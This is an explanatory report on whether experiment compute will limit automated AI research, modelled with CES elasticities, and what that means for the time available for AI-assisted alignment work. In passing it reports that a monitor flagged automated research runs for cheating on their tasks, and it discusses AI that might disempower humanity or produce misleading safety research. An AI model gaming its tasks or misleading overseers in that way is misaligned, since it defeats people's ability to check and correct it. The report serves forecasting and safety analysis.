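# Experiment compute as a limit on automated AI research, and what it implies for the time available for AI-assisted alignment work

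## What is the dispute, and why does it affect the time available for alignment work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has two main inputs. The first is the thinking that goes into proposing ideas, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. The second is computing power, or compute, which is needed to test whether the ideas work. AI systems now do a growing share of the thinking, and the supply of it could multiply many times over within a few years. The supply of compute grows more slowly because it depends on building chip factories, data centres and power supply. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about how this imbalance will affect the pace of research. Some expect a shortage of compute for experiments to limit automated researchers to a modest speed-up of AI progress. Others expect abundant thinking to make up for most of the missing compute.

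The answer matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and keeping them under effective oversight. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems far more capable than people. Leading AI companies hope AI systems will do much of this work, and the time available for it depends partly on how fast capabilities advance.

### The alignment window

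*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists two teams that set out to automate alignment research: OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give the companies' own AI systems a growing role.

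Such plans depend on the *alignment window*, the period from when AI systems become useful for alignment research until they are so capable that a failure of alignment would be a catastrophe. The closest published idea is the "sweet spot" that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *AI for AI safety*, a zone of capability in which AI systems could radically improve safety work but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The alignment window is roughly the time that AI development spends in that zone, so its length depends on how wide the zone is and how fast capabilities cross it. Better security and monitoring can widen the zone, but the dispute over compute is about how fast capabilities cross it. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that no such zone exists, or that developers will pass through it too quickly for it to matter.

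Cotra thought the default might be about twelve months from the automation of AI research to a superintelligence beyond human control, and would much prefer ten or twenty years. A year is short for alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) points out that some alignment failures appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. People also have to check what the automated researchers produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-produced alignment research could convince developers that a badly misaligned system is safe even if the AI agents doing the research did not intend sabotage, partly because its errors would be harder for people to spot than errors in human work. If that is right, much of the value of a longer window is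 the time it gives people to check the research.

A long window does not guarantee that companies will use it for alignment work. Cotra's main worry was that they would not redirect enough of their AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might put only 100 of them on it.

### What an AI company spends its money on

A frontier AI company pays for researchers, engineers and compute. It uses compute to test research ideas (*experiment compute*, K), to carry out the final training run for each model it releases, and to run trained models for customers and its own staff (*inference compute*). *Cognitive labour* (L) is the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. An automated researcher is a trained model, so it supplies cognitive labour and uses inference compute. It does not supply experiment compute, and a chip running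 it cannot run an experiment at the same time.

Final training runs account for a small part of AI companies' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Besides experiments, the rest includes generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never release. The figures also measure dollars rather than calculations performed, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large training runs do. Still, most of the spending goes on finding out what works.

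Spending on compute is growing fast. OpenAI's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes, roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Little is known about how much of this goes to running AI systems that do research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for figures on what companies spend on inference for research and found none.

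Companies can make AI more capable by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. *Algorithmic efficiency* (A) describes how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability, and its growth is called *software progress*. If a company can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, A has tripled. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The estimates of software progress they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on the scale of training and on whether they cover only the initial training on text or also everything done to the model afterwards.

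The two routes differ in how soon one improvement can speed up the next. A company can use an improved model for further research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Forecasters who expect very rapid change therefore focus on the *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI accelerates AI progress by improving its own algorithms, without more hardware. A shortage of experiment compute might prevent this.

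### Complements and substitutes

The dispute is about how far ingenuity can increase the research done with a given amount of experiment compute. Experiment compute is to AI research what an oven is to a bakery. Bakers can substitute for a mixing machine, since more of them can knead by hand if it breaks. But bakers and ovens are complements, so with one oven, a second baker helps and a twentieth has nothing to do. Good bakers can still get more bread from that oven than careless ones by loading it more tightly and spoiling fewer batches.

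Economists measure how easily a firm can replace labour with compute using the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm that keeps its output the same at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. The two inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0, the firm needs them in fixed proportions, so extra labour adds no output without extra compute.

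Researchers usually turn σ into a forecast with a *CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function*, a formula for output from two inputs in which σ is the same at every mix of them. This is a strong assumption when one input might grow a thousandfold. The function raises each input to a power ρ (rho), takes a weighted average of the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. The weight on experiment compute is the *compute share* (α).

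The exponent ρ is another way to express σ, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or equivalently ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes, so a σ of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.43. The *Cobb–Douglas* case, where σ = 1 and ρ = 0, lies between the two, and there more of one input always helps, with diminishing effect. When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise.

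Oberfield and Raval estimated the value of 0.7 in 2014 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used it as an example of a value that might hold for AI research, for which they knew of no good estimate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, quotes their argument at length and replies to it.

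The meaning of σ varies across the technical literature. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, it measures how well one research task can replace another. The paper's model leaves out experiment compute, though the paper notes that compute could be a strong complement to research labour.

### The argument in steps

The case for a long alignment window can be put as a chain:

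1. AI systems take over AI research, and cognitive labour multiplies.
2. Experiment compute grows far more slowly.
3. Cognitive labour and experiment compute are strong complements, so a flood of labour alone raises research output only a little.
4. Software progress therefore speeds up only modestly, catastrophically dangerous systems arrive later, and the window lasts for years.

Both camps can accept that research labour will multiply, although some tasks may prove hard to automate. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Cunningham and colleagues take recent growth in experiment compute to be about threefold a year, which is very fast for an industrial input but slow compared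 with a thousandfold jump in labour.

The main dispute is over how far research labour can replace experiment compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) summarises the two positions. Those who expect a weak bottleneck think more labour can replace many experiments, through better ideas, more careful choice of what to test, and small trial runs before large ones. Those who expect a strong bottleneck, including the Epoch researchers, think even the best ideas eventually need a test that uses a lot of compute. Davidson's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between about 0.83 and 1, so he stops short of calling the inputs substitutes. He differs only in degree from someone who holds that σ is 0.7, but the difference matters a great deal if labour increases by a very large amount.

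Davidson also disputes the claim that the supply of experiments grows slowly. He argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so software progress relieves the shortage. Sceptics answer that the informative experiments are *near-frontier* ones, whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training run. Greater efficiency doesn't let a company run more of these, they say, because it improves the largest run too.

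Chan and colleagues forecast how much AI progress would speed up after full automation if no other bottleneck emerged. They assume that *returns to research* (r), the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency produced by one doubling of research input, would stay between 1.2 and 1.9, the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill drew from past AI progress. The pace of progress would then rise tenfold within about a year and a half, at which point a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether compute would be a bottleneck "mixed". Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the pair's attempt to measure σ as inconclusive.

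### Which part of the window is at stake

The alignment window begins well before AI systems do most AI research, and by a modest standard it has already begun. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI systems devised training methods that reduced known faults in other models. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs for cheating, and none of the confirmed attempts were among the reported methods. The successes were limited to faults that people can already test for, which excludes rare faults and those nobody has seen yet. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's overall research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

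At this early stage, σ hardly matters. Suppose research output follows a CES function with equal weights on labour and compute, and compute is fixed. If AI tools double the effective amount of labour, output rises by 41% when σ is 1 and by 38% when σ is 0.7, a difference too small to detect in practice. If labour grows a hundredfold, output rises tenfold when σ is 1 but less than fourfold when σ is 0.7. The two camps can therefore agree about nearly everything that has happened so far and still expect very different results once AI systems do most of the research.

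Cotra's twelve months also begin at that point, when AI research is already automated. A strong compute bottleneck would lengthen the period in which AI systems can contribute most to alignment research. Carlsmith warns that in this same period they are also closest to being able to disempower humanity, and capable enough to drive rapid AI progress if companies use them for that.

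## Why do Epoch researchers and others expect experiment compute to hold back automated researchers?

The compute objection stems partly from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* In it, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho examined whether automating AI research would set off an explosion if that research depended on labour alone. They concluded that the data are consistent with an explosion but give no strong evidence for one. They also warned that a model without experiments could make an explosion look more likely than it is.

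### What software research has returned so far

The three researchers used a standard economic model of how research produces ideas, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, E is the research effort going into it, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when effort increases, and β determines how much harder further gains become as the software improves. The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β.

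If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. E then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and more time if r is below 1.

The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how many rating points each update adds. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho measured efficiency by converting those points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same improvement. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Their central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12. This is weak evidence against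 an explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

These tests are themselves experiments, however, so the estimate measures how chess software improves as developers run more experiments. It doesn't show what would happen if many more developers had to share the same number of tests, which is the situation that worries the compute sceptics.

The researchers had much less data on four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming, and software that solves logical puzzles known as SAT problems. For each field, they had a single average rate of progress and measured effort by counting the authors who published relevant work. Their median estimates of r were above 1 in all four fields, but none was significantly above 1, and they put more weight on chess. In two of the fields, the data also measured a different kind of efficiency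 from the one in the model. The vision data track the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data track how much experience a system needs, whereas the explosion argument depends on how many automated researchers a given set of chips can run.

If the authors being counted had faster computers every year, counting them attributes to people some progress that was due to their machines, which makes r too high for a world in which research labour multiplies and compute stands still. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho note that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let people explore more complex algorithms. They believed that experiments probably contribute a lot to efficiency gains, and that better software might not greatly reduce the compute those experiments need. If so, the labour-only model overstates the chance of an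 explosion.

Their doubts were about software alone. For the whole American economy, they cite an r of about 0.32 from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and they got 0.25 in their own replication. Software research looks far more productive. They wrote that accelerating growth looks likely if AI automates research and the compute for running AI systems also expands.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for complementarity

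In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett followed the warning with a forecast in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which is mainly about where AI will create economic value but has one section on AI research. They put the chance of a software explosion at about even if researchers' effort were the only input, but considered that assumption "most likely incorrect" because research also needs the data that experiments produce. A company that runs short of compute for experiments has to wait for more chips, and AI can speed up chip-making only if businesses deploy it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond.

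Erdil and Barnett first point out that, among the software fields they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as they acknowledge, it can't show how strongly experiments and labour complement each other. That is because in a CES function like the one described earlier, tripling both labour and compute triples output at every value of σ, so the elasticity matters only when one input grows faster than the other. The two growth rates could also match for reasons unrelated to how research works. Investors' money paid for chips and researchers at the same time, and better algorithms gave companies a reason to buy more chips.

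Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI, so they look to the rest of the economy, where they say inputs are commonly complementary. Their one example is Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for manufacturing, which they think is low enough to end a software explosion before efficiency has improved tenfold.

This is an argument from a base rate, and it would be stronger with more than one case. It also extrapolates far beyond the conditions behind the manufacturing figure. Factories adjust their mix of workers and machines to ordinary changes in wages and prices, whereas automated research could change the ratio of labour to compute a thousandfold. σ might be higher than the figure suggests if companies reorganise research around abundant thinking, or lower if they use up the easy ways of saving compute early on. Davidson, at Forethought, replies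 that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than in the industries economists usually study.

Erdil and Barnett also note that scientists have been automating parts of their work for decades, with software libraries, labour-saving laboratory equipment and, more recently, language models that write code, yet scientific progress has not sped up dramatically. They take this as a sign that research tasks complement one another, so that when one is sped up, the others still limit overall progress.

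That is a different elasticity from the one in dispute. Suppose coding takes a fifth of a researcher's time and a new tool makes it instantaneous. The researcher can then get at most 25% more done, even with unlimited compute for experiments. Past tools would therefore have had modest effects whether or not labour can replace compute. Fully automated researchers would speed up all the thinking at once, which would remove this obstacle and leave only the experiments. Erdil and Barnett concede that the history does not bear directly on experiments. It also leaves out what has happened since they wrote. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that by November 2026 outside evaluators were guessing that AI had caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, but cautions that the assessment relies on data the public can't see.

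The case therefore rests mostly on analogy, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledged. They called the quality of their evidence low and allowed that σ for AI research might be 1 or more. Until someone measures it, they expect AI research to behave like other kinds of production and consider a software explosion unlikely. That is a sensible default, but fairly modest direct evidence should be enough to change it. Whitfill and Wu, who looked for such evidence, write that complementarity is "not at all obvious".

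It is also not Epoch AI's official position. Posts in the organisation's newsletter, such as You (2026), *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, carry a notice that they "solely represent the views of the authors". Epoch's staff differ on the question, and Ho later worked with Whitfill on estimates of returns to research that were above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu have since left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work across the economy. That gives Erdil a commercial interest in the 2025 article's main thesis, though not obviously in its claims about experiments.

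### Researchers and experiments compete for chips

*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an Inference Magazine essay from around the start of 2025, mainly argues that AI companies are short of compute for experiments rather than researchers. Its main evidence is a remark by Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, that the Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute".

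If Douglas's offhand guess about the effect of adding compute is roughly right, compute matters a great deal. But his guess is much weaker evidence about σ, because the dispute is about the effect of adding labour. In a CES function with σ = 1, his guess implies an exponent of about 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on labour, so a thousandfold increase in labour would raise output about eightfold. With σ = 0.7, it implies a compute share of about 0.8, and no amount of extra labour could even double output.

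The essay's other argument takes the perspective of a company's chief scientist. Experiment clusters cost billions of dollars, while a researcher costs between a few hundred thousand and a few million a year. If chips sit idle for lack of ideas, the company should hire more people. If its best researchers have more ideas than they can implement, it should hire engineers to help them. A well-run company will therefore keep its chips busy, and its researchers will always feel short of them. This explains why researchers complain about compute, but they would complain at any value of σ, because the company keeps hiring until compute is scarce.

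A bigger problem is that automated researchers need chips too. According to the essay, if a company had an AI researcher whose ideas were 90% as good as those of its best people, it should run no copies of it, because the chips would be better used for the experiments those people want. Giving up experiments to run the AI is worthwhile only if its ideas are better than theirs. A company can already have this problem with human staff, since a new researcher takes compute from colleagues who may use it better.

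How much this matters depends on how many chips it takes to run the AI researchers. The essay's "extremely rough guesses" gave experiments only about 10% of a company's compute, so running a large number of AI researchers would quickly reduce what was left for experiments. Since then, the share of the chip supply needed to run a given AI system has fallen sharply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Forecasters who expect very fast progress also assume that running AI researchers will take little compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years, has the leading company using 5–10% of its compute to run AI systems and 35% for research experiments.

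The essay acknowledges that it could be wrong if AI researchers become very cheap to run, or if they become much better than people at predicting how experiments will turn out. A researcher who can foresee a result does not need to use compute to find it, so total output could rise dramatically with the same number of experiments. The essay expresses doubt that there is much room to improve the decisions that commit the most compute, about which ideas go into the largest training runs. Very able people with long experience already make these decisions, and results at a small scale sometimes reverse at a larger one. This is a guess about the limits of judgement, and much of the dispute over σ is about whether it is right.

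### How much compute goes to experiments?

OpenAI appears to spend a substantial share of its research compute budget on experiments, which is consistent with experiment compute holding back its research. About 90% of its research compute spending in 2024 went on things other than final training runs. Experiments made up at most that share, because the figure also includes generating synthetic training data and training unreleased models.

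Epoch AI began its estimate with press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it counted research as $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three to five and a half months.

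The guess about accounting makes little difference. If research cost $1 billion instead of $2 billion, final runs would still account for only about 12% of the total. A bigger uncertainty is that nobody outside the company knows how much of the other 90% or so went on experiments. But Epoch AI estimates that research and development other than final runs took roughly two-thirds of all compute spending. If even a quarter of that went on experiments, their share would be larger than the Inference essay guessed.

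Figures for other companies are no more detailed. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's 2025 spending on training models as $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, with no separate category for experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to use a larger share of their research compute for final runs, because they can learn what works from others and skip some of the exploration. MiniMax's share is about twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai is also a follower and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends largely on its video models, and falls to about 12% without them.

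The expectation is relevant to the debate over σ because knowledge can replace compute when others have already run the experiments. A company that already knows which ideas work can skip many of the experiments that established it. Automated researchers at the frontier would have to gain that knowledge by reasoning, or by getting more out of the experiments they do run. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show even how much followers save.

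Heavy spending on experiments supports the claim that they are an important input, but it does not show that labour is a poor substitute for them. A company might spend most of its research budget on compute whether σ is 0.7, 1 or 2, depending on prices and how heavily the work relies on compute. The AI 2027 forecasters give experiments the largest single share of compute and still expect an intelligence explosion.

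Changes in spending over time would be more informative. As AI makes research labour cheaper, companies should spend a growing share of their research budgets on experiments if labour and compute are complements, and a shrinking share if they are substitutes. Testing this would require separate spending figures for experiments and for AI systems that do research, and companies publish neither.

### Brakes besides compute

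Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar case that relies less on economics. In *State of play of AI progress*, his spring 2025 reply to AI 2027, he thought progress was "too correlated with increased compute" to become a self-sustaining loop. He also doubted that companies would let AI systems freely use billions of dollars' worth of chips. Compute was scarce at all the leading companies, and they were using most of their research compute for fairly predictable gains in the next model.

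The correlation has the same weakness as Erdil and Barnett's matching growth rates. The claim about budgets is more specific, and it concerns what managers will choose to do. Managers could change their minds if automated researchers began to deliver more per chip than people do, and at OpenAI they may be doing so. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown reportedly described AI that can do AI research as the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell. The report appears in the introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

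Lambert proposed testing his view by checking whether companies devote a falling share of their compute to research and a rising share to serving customers. As a baseline, Epoch AI estimates that research and development took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. A later fall in that share could mean either that extra compute no longer advanced research enough to be worthwhile, or that sales had grown even faster than research.

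Much of Lambert's case is about judgement. While building Tülu 3, an open model, he and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that an AI system steadily optimising a single score would be unlikely to make. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, he expects AI to take over engineering and routine experiments, but progress to stay closer to linear than exponential. He argues that thousands of copies of similar models will tend to have similar ideas, so each additional copy adds less. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers "and time to run experiments".

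Only the last part of that is a compute bottleneck. If AI systems acquired better judgement than the best researchers, they would remove the shortage of intuition but would still have to wait for experiments. Lambert also describes how AI-assisted engineers already get more out of existing compute by keeping chips busier, which permanently raises the rate at which a company can run experiments. That rate can't keep rising this way for ever, because no chip can be more than fully occupied.

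Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for his forecasts about solar power, estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have often underestimated AI. As summarised by Smith, who published the essay, Naam's reasons are that AI can so far automate only short stretches of the research process, that each increase in capability speeds up research by less than the last, and that faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration yet, which does not fit well with Anthropic's later assessment.

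Others who have modelled the same feedback are less confident that it is weak. Two economists at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a METR research note (2026), they list shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the things that could make an acceleration fade. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

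Naam's argument also combines several possible causes of slow progress, which have different remedies. A low r means that ideas get harder to find, so progress would slow even if labour could replace experiments perfectly. A low σ means that good ideas have to wait for chips, so more chips would help at once. Slow automation delays the arrival of abundant AI labour but doesn't limit what that labour could do once it arrives. As evidence of slow automation, Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a common extrapolation from benchmarks overstates by a factor of 33 the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's own work.

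The three causes would affect the alignment window differently. Slow automation postpones the period when AI systems do most of the research. Low returns would lengthen that period whatever the value of σ. A compute bottleneck would lengthen it only while companies could not get enough chips, and they are buying chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that total compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

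## How does the elasticity limit the speed of research?

With K for experiment compute, L for cognitive labour and Y for research output, the CES function is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The formula is easiest to read if K, L and Y all equal 1 today, so that L = 100 means a hundred times today's labour and Y = 5 means five times today's research output. In these units, 1% more compute raises today's output by α per cent, and 1% more labour raises it by 1 − α per cent. The exponent 1/ρ is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches 0 the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α).

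### The speed ceiling

Suppose labour multiplies while experiment compute stays at today's level. With K = 1, the formula becomes:

Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. At ρ = −0.5, for example, it is one divided by the square root of L, so ten thousand times today's labour brings it down to 0.01. The labour term eventually disappears, and output approaches the *speed ceiling*:

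M = α^(1/ρ)

The case ρ = −1 is like a project that takes one week of thinking and one week of waiting for experiments, with no overlap. Infinitely fast thinking would eliminate the first week and halve the total time, so M is 2. When ρ is closer to zero, researchers can also use their extra thinking to shorten the wait, for instance by choosing experiments better, so M is higher.

The table shows research output as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed and α = 0.5, the value Davidson assumes in his Forethought note.

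| ρ | σ | 10 times today's labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.43 | 0.70 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

With ten times today's labour, output is between 2.3 and 3.2 times today's level in every row except the top one. With a thousand times today's labour, roughly the increase to expect from full automation, output in the same rows ranges from 3.8 to 32 times today's level.

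For the weak complements near the bottom of the table, output at plausible amounts of labour matters much more than the high ceiling M, because output approaches that ceiling so slowly as labour grows. When σ is 0.7, reaching half the ceiling takes twelve times today's labour. When ρ is −0.2, it takes about 14,000 times today's labour, and when ρ is −0.1, about 280 billion times. In that last case, even a millionfold increase in labour would bring output to only about a tenth of the ceiling of 1,024.

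Davidson judges that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make no big difference until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. This judgement somewhat favours his case, because when labour has grown a thousandfold, output is already three times as high at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. Someone planning alignment work would care whether research goes ten or thirty times as fast, even though the gap looks small on a logarithmic chart.

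### The compute share

Davidson treats α as less important than ρ and sets it at 0.5 for convenience. Compute's share of a company's research budget gives a rough estimate of α, because a company that minimises its costs will divide the budget according to how much each input adds to output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for most of the remainder, α is closer to two-thirds.

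When σ = 0.7, raising α from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the ceiling from 5.0 to 2.6, and a thousandfold increase in labour brings output to only 2.4 times today's. When σ = 1, the same increase in labour multiplies output by 10 instead of 32. Lowering ρ from 0 to −0.2 while leaving α at 1/2 has almost exactly the same effect. Forecasters who use the same σ but different values of α could therefore disagree widely about how fast automated research would go.

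The compute share α also affects what the ceiling implies about ρ. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, which rules out any ρ below −0.3 if α = 0.5, and any ρ below about −0.18 if α = 2/3.

The true α could be higher than the spending share. If a company cannot buy all the chips it wants at the going price, an extra chip is worth more to its research than it costs, so the spending share understates how much the research depends on compute. α could also fall if companies found methods that rely less on experiments, a possibility the standard formula excludes by holding α constant. If α fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 would rise from 5 to 25.

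### Adding time

The CES function gives the speed of research at one moment. Over time, ideas become harder to find, and better software allows a company to run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu represent both effects by putting the CES function inside Jones's model of research:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1 − β) × F^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises, and F is research effort, the output of the CES function. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used, except that F now depends on experiments as well as labour. λ is usually assumed to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. As before, a positive β means ideas get harder to find, and r equals λ/β.

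If λ is below 1, the ceiling on the pace of progress is lower than the ceiling on research effort. If research effort can grow to at most 32 times its present level, progress can reach 32 times its present pace when λ is 1, but less than six times when λ is 0.5.

Labour in this model consists of human researchers plus copies of an AI system that can fully replace them. Once the copies greatly outnumber the people, L grows in proportion to A, as research effort did in the labour-only model. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model of this kind describes a growing supply of AI labour rather than growing intelligence. Ord regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

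### When does progress keep accelerating?

Suppose A rises by 1%. Ideas become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of A by β%. The company can also run 1% more AI researchers. If this raises research effort by s%, it raises the growth rate by λs%. Progress therefore accelerates as long as λs is greater than β. When β is positive, this is the same as r × s being greater than 1.

With compute fixed at today's level, the CES function gives:

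s = (1 − α)L^ρ / [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]

As labour multiplies, s falls towards zero if σ is below 1, stays at 1 − α if σ equals 1, and rises towards 1 if σ is above 1. This leads to Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, by which they mean explosive growth in algorithmic efficiency with every other input fixed.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β is negative |
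| σ = 1 | r(1 − α) is above 1 |
| σ above 1 | r is above 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

When σ equals 1, returns to research have to be high enough to make up for compute not growing. r must be above 2 if α is a half, and above 3 if α is two-thirds. The central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use, from 1.2 to 1.9, are below both thresholds.

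When σ is above 1, labour can almost entirely replace experiments. The condition is then the same as in a model without experiments, the case Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho first analysed.

The estimates in Chan and colleagues' forecast imply an explosion under one of these conditions and a slowdown under the other. The forecast averages estimates for three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and leaves out compute bottlenecks for simplicity. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. But if σ is 1 and α is a half, the compute bottleneck lowers the effective λ to 0.70, below β, and each doubling takes about 24% longer than the last. The estimates are also rough, since a λ of 1.40 would mean that researchers help one another more than they duplicate work, contrary to the usual assumption.

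Davidson nevertheless thinks that returns are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if ρ is 0. With his α of 0.5, an explosion requires an r above 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published estimates of r that reach this level, including a range of 1 to 4 from earlier work by Daniel Eth and Davidson. But it also gives five central figures from other studies and its own calibration, and four of them are below 1.5. His confidence is therefore justified only if r is fairly high or the compute share is well below a half.

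### A ceiling and a dying loop are different things

Arguments about the compute bottleneck often combine the claim that research speed has a ceiling with the separate claim that the feedback from better software to faster research is too weak to sustain itself. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but the feedback still dies out if r(1 − α) is below 1. When σ is below 1 there is a ceiling, but progress can still become much faster for a while.

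The table shows how large the difference can be when r = 1.5 (with λ = 1 and β = 2/3) and α = 0.5. In this example, automation multiplies labour a thousandfold at once, and labour then grows in proportion to A while compute stays fixed. The table gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as a multiple of its rate just before automation.

| Elasticity | On automation | After A has risen 10-fold | After A has risen 100-fold |
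|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| σ = 0.83 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| σ = 1 | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| Perfect substitutes | 500 | 1,080 | 2,320 |

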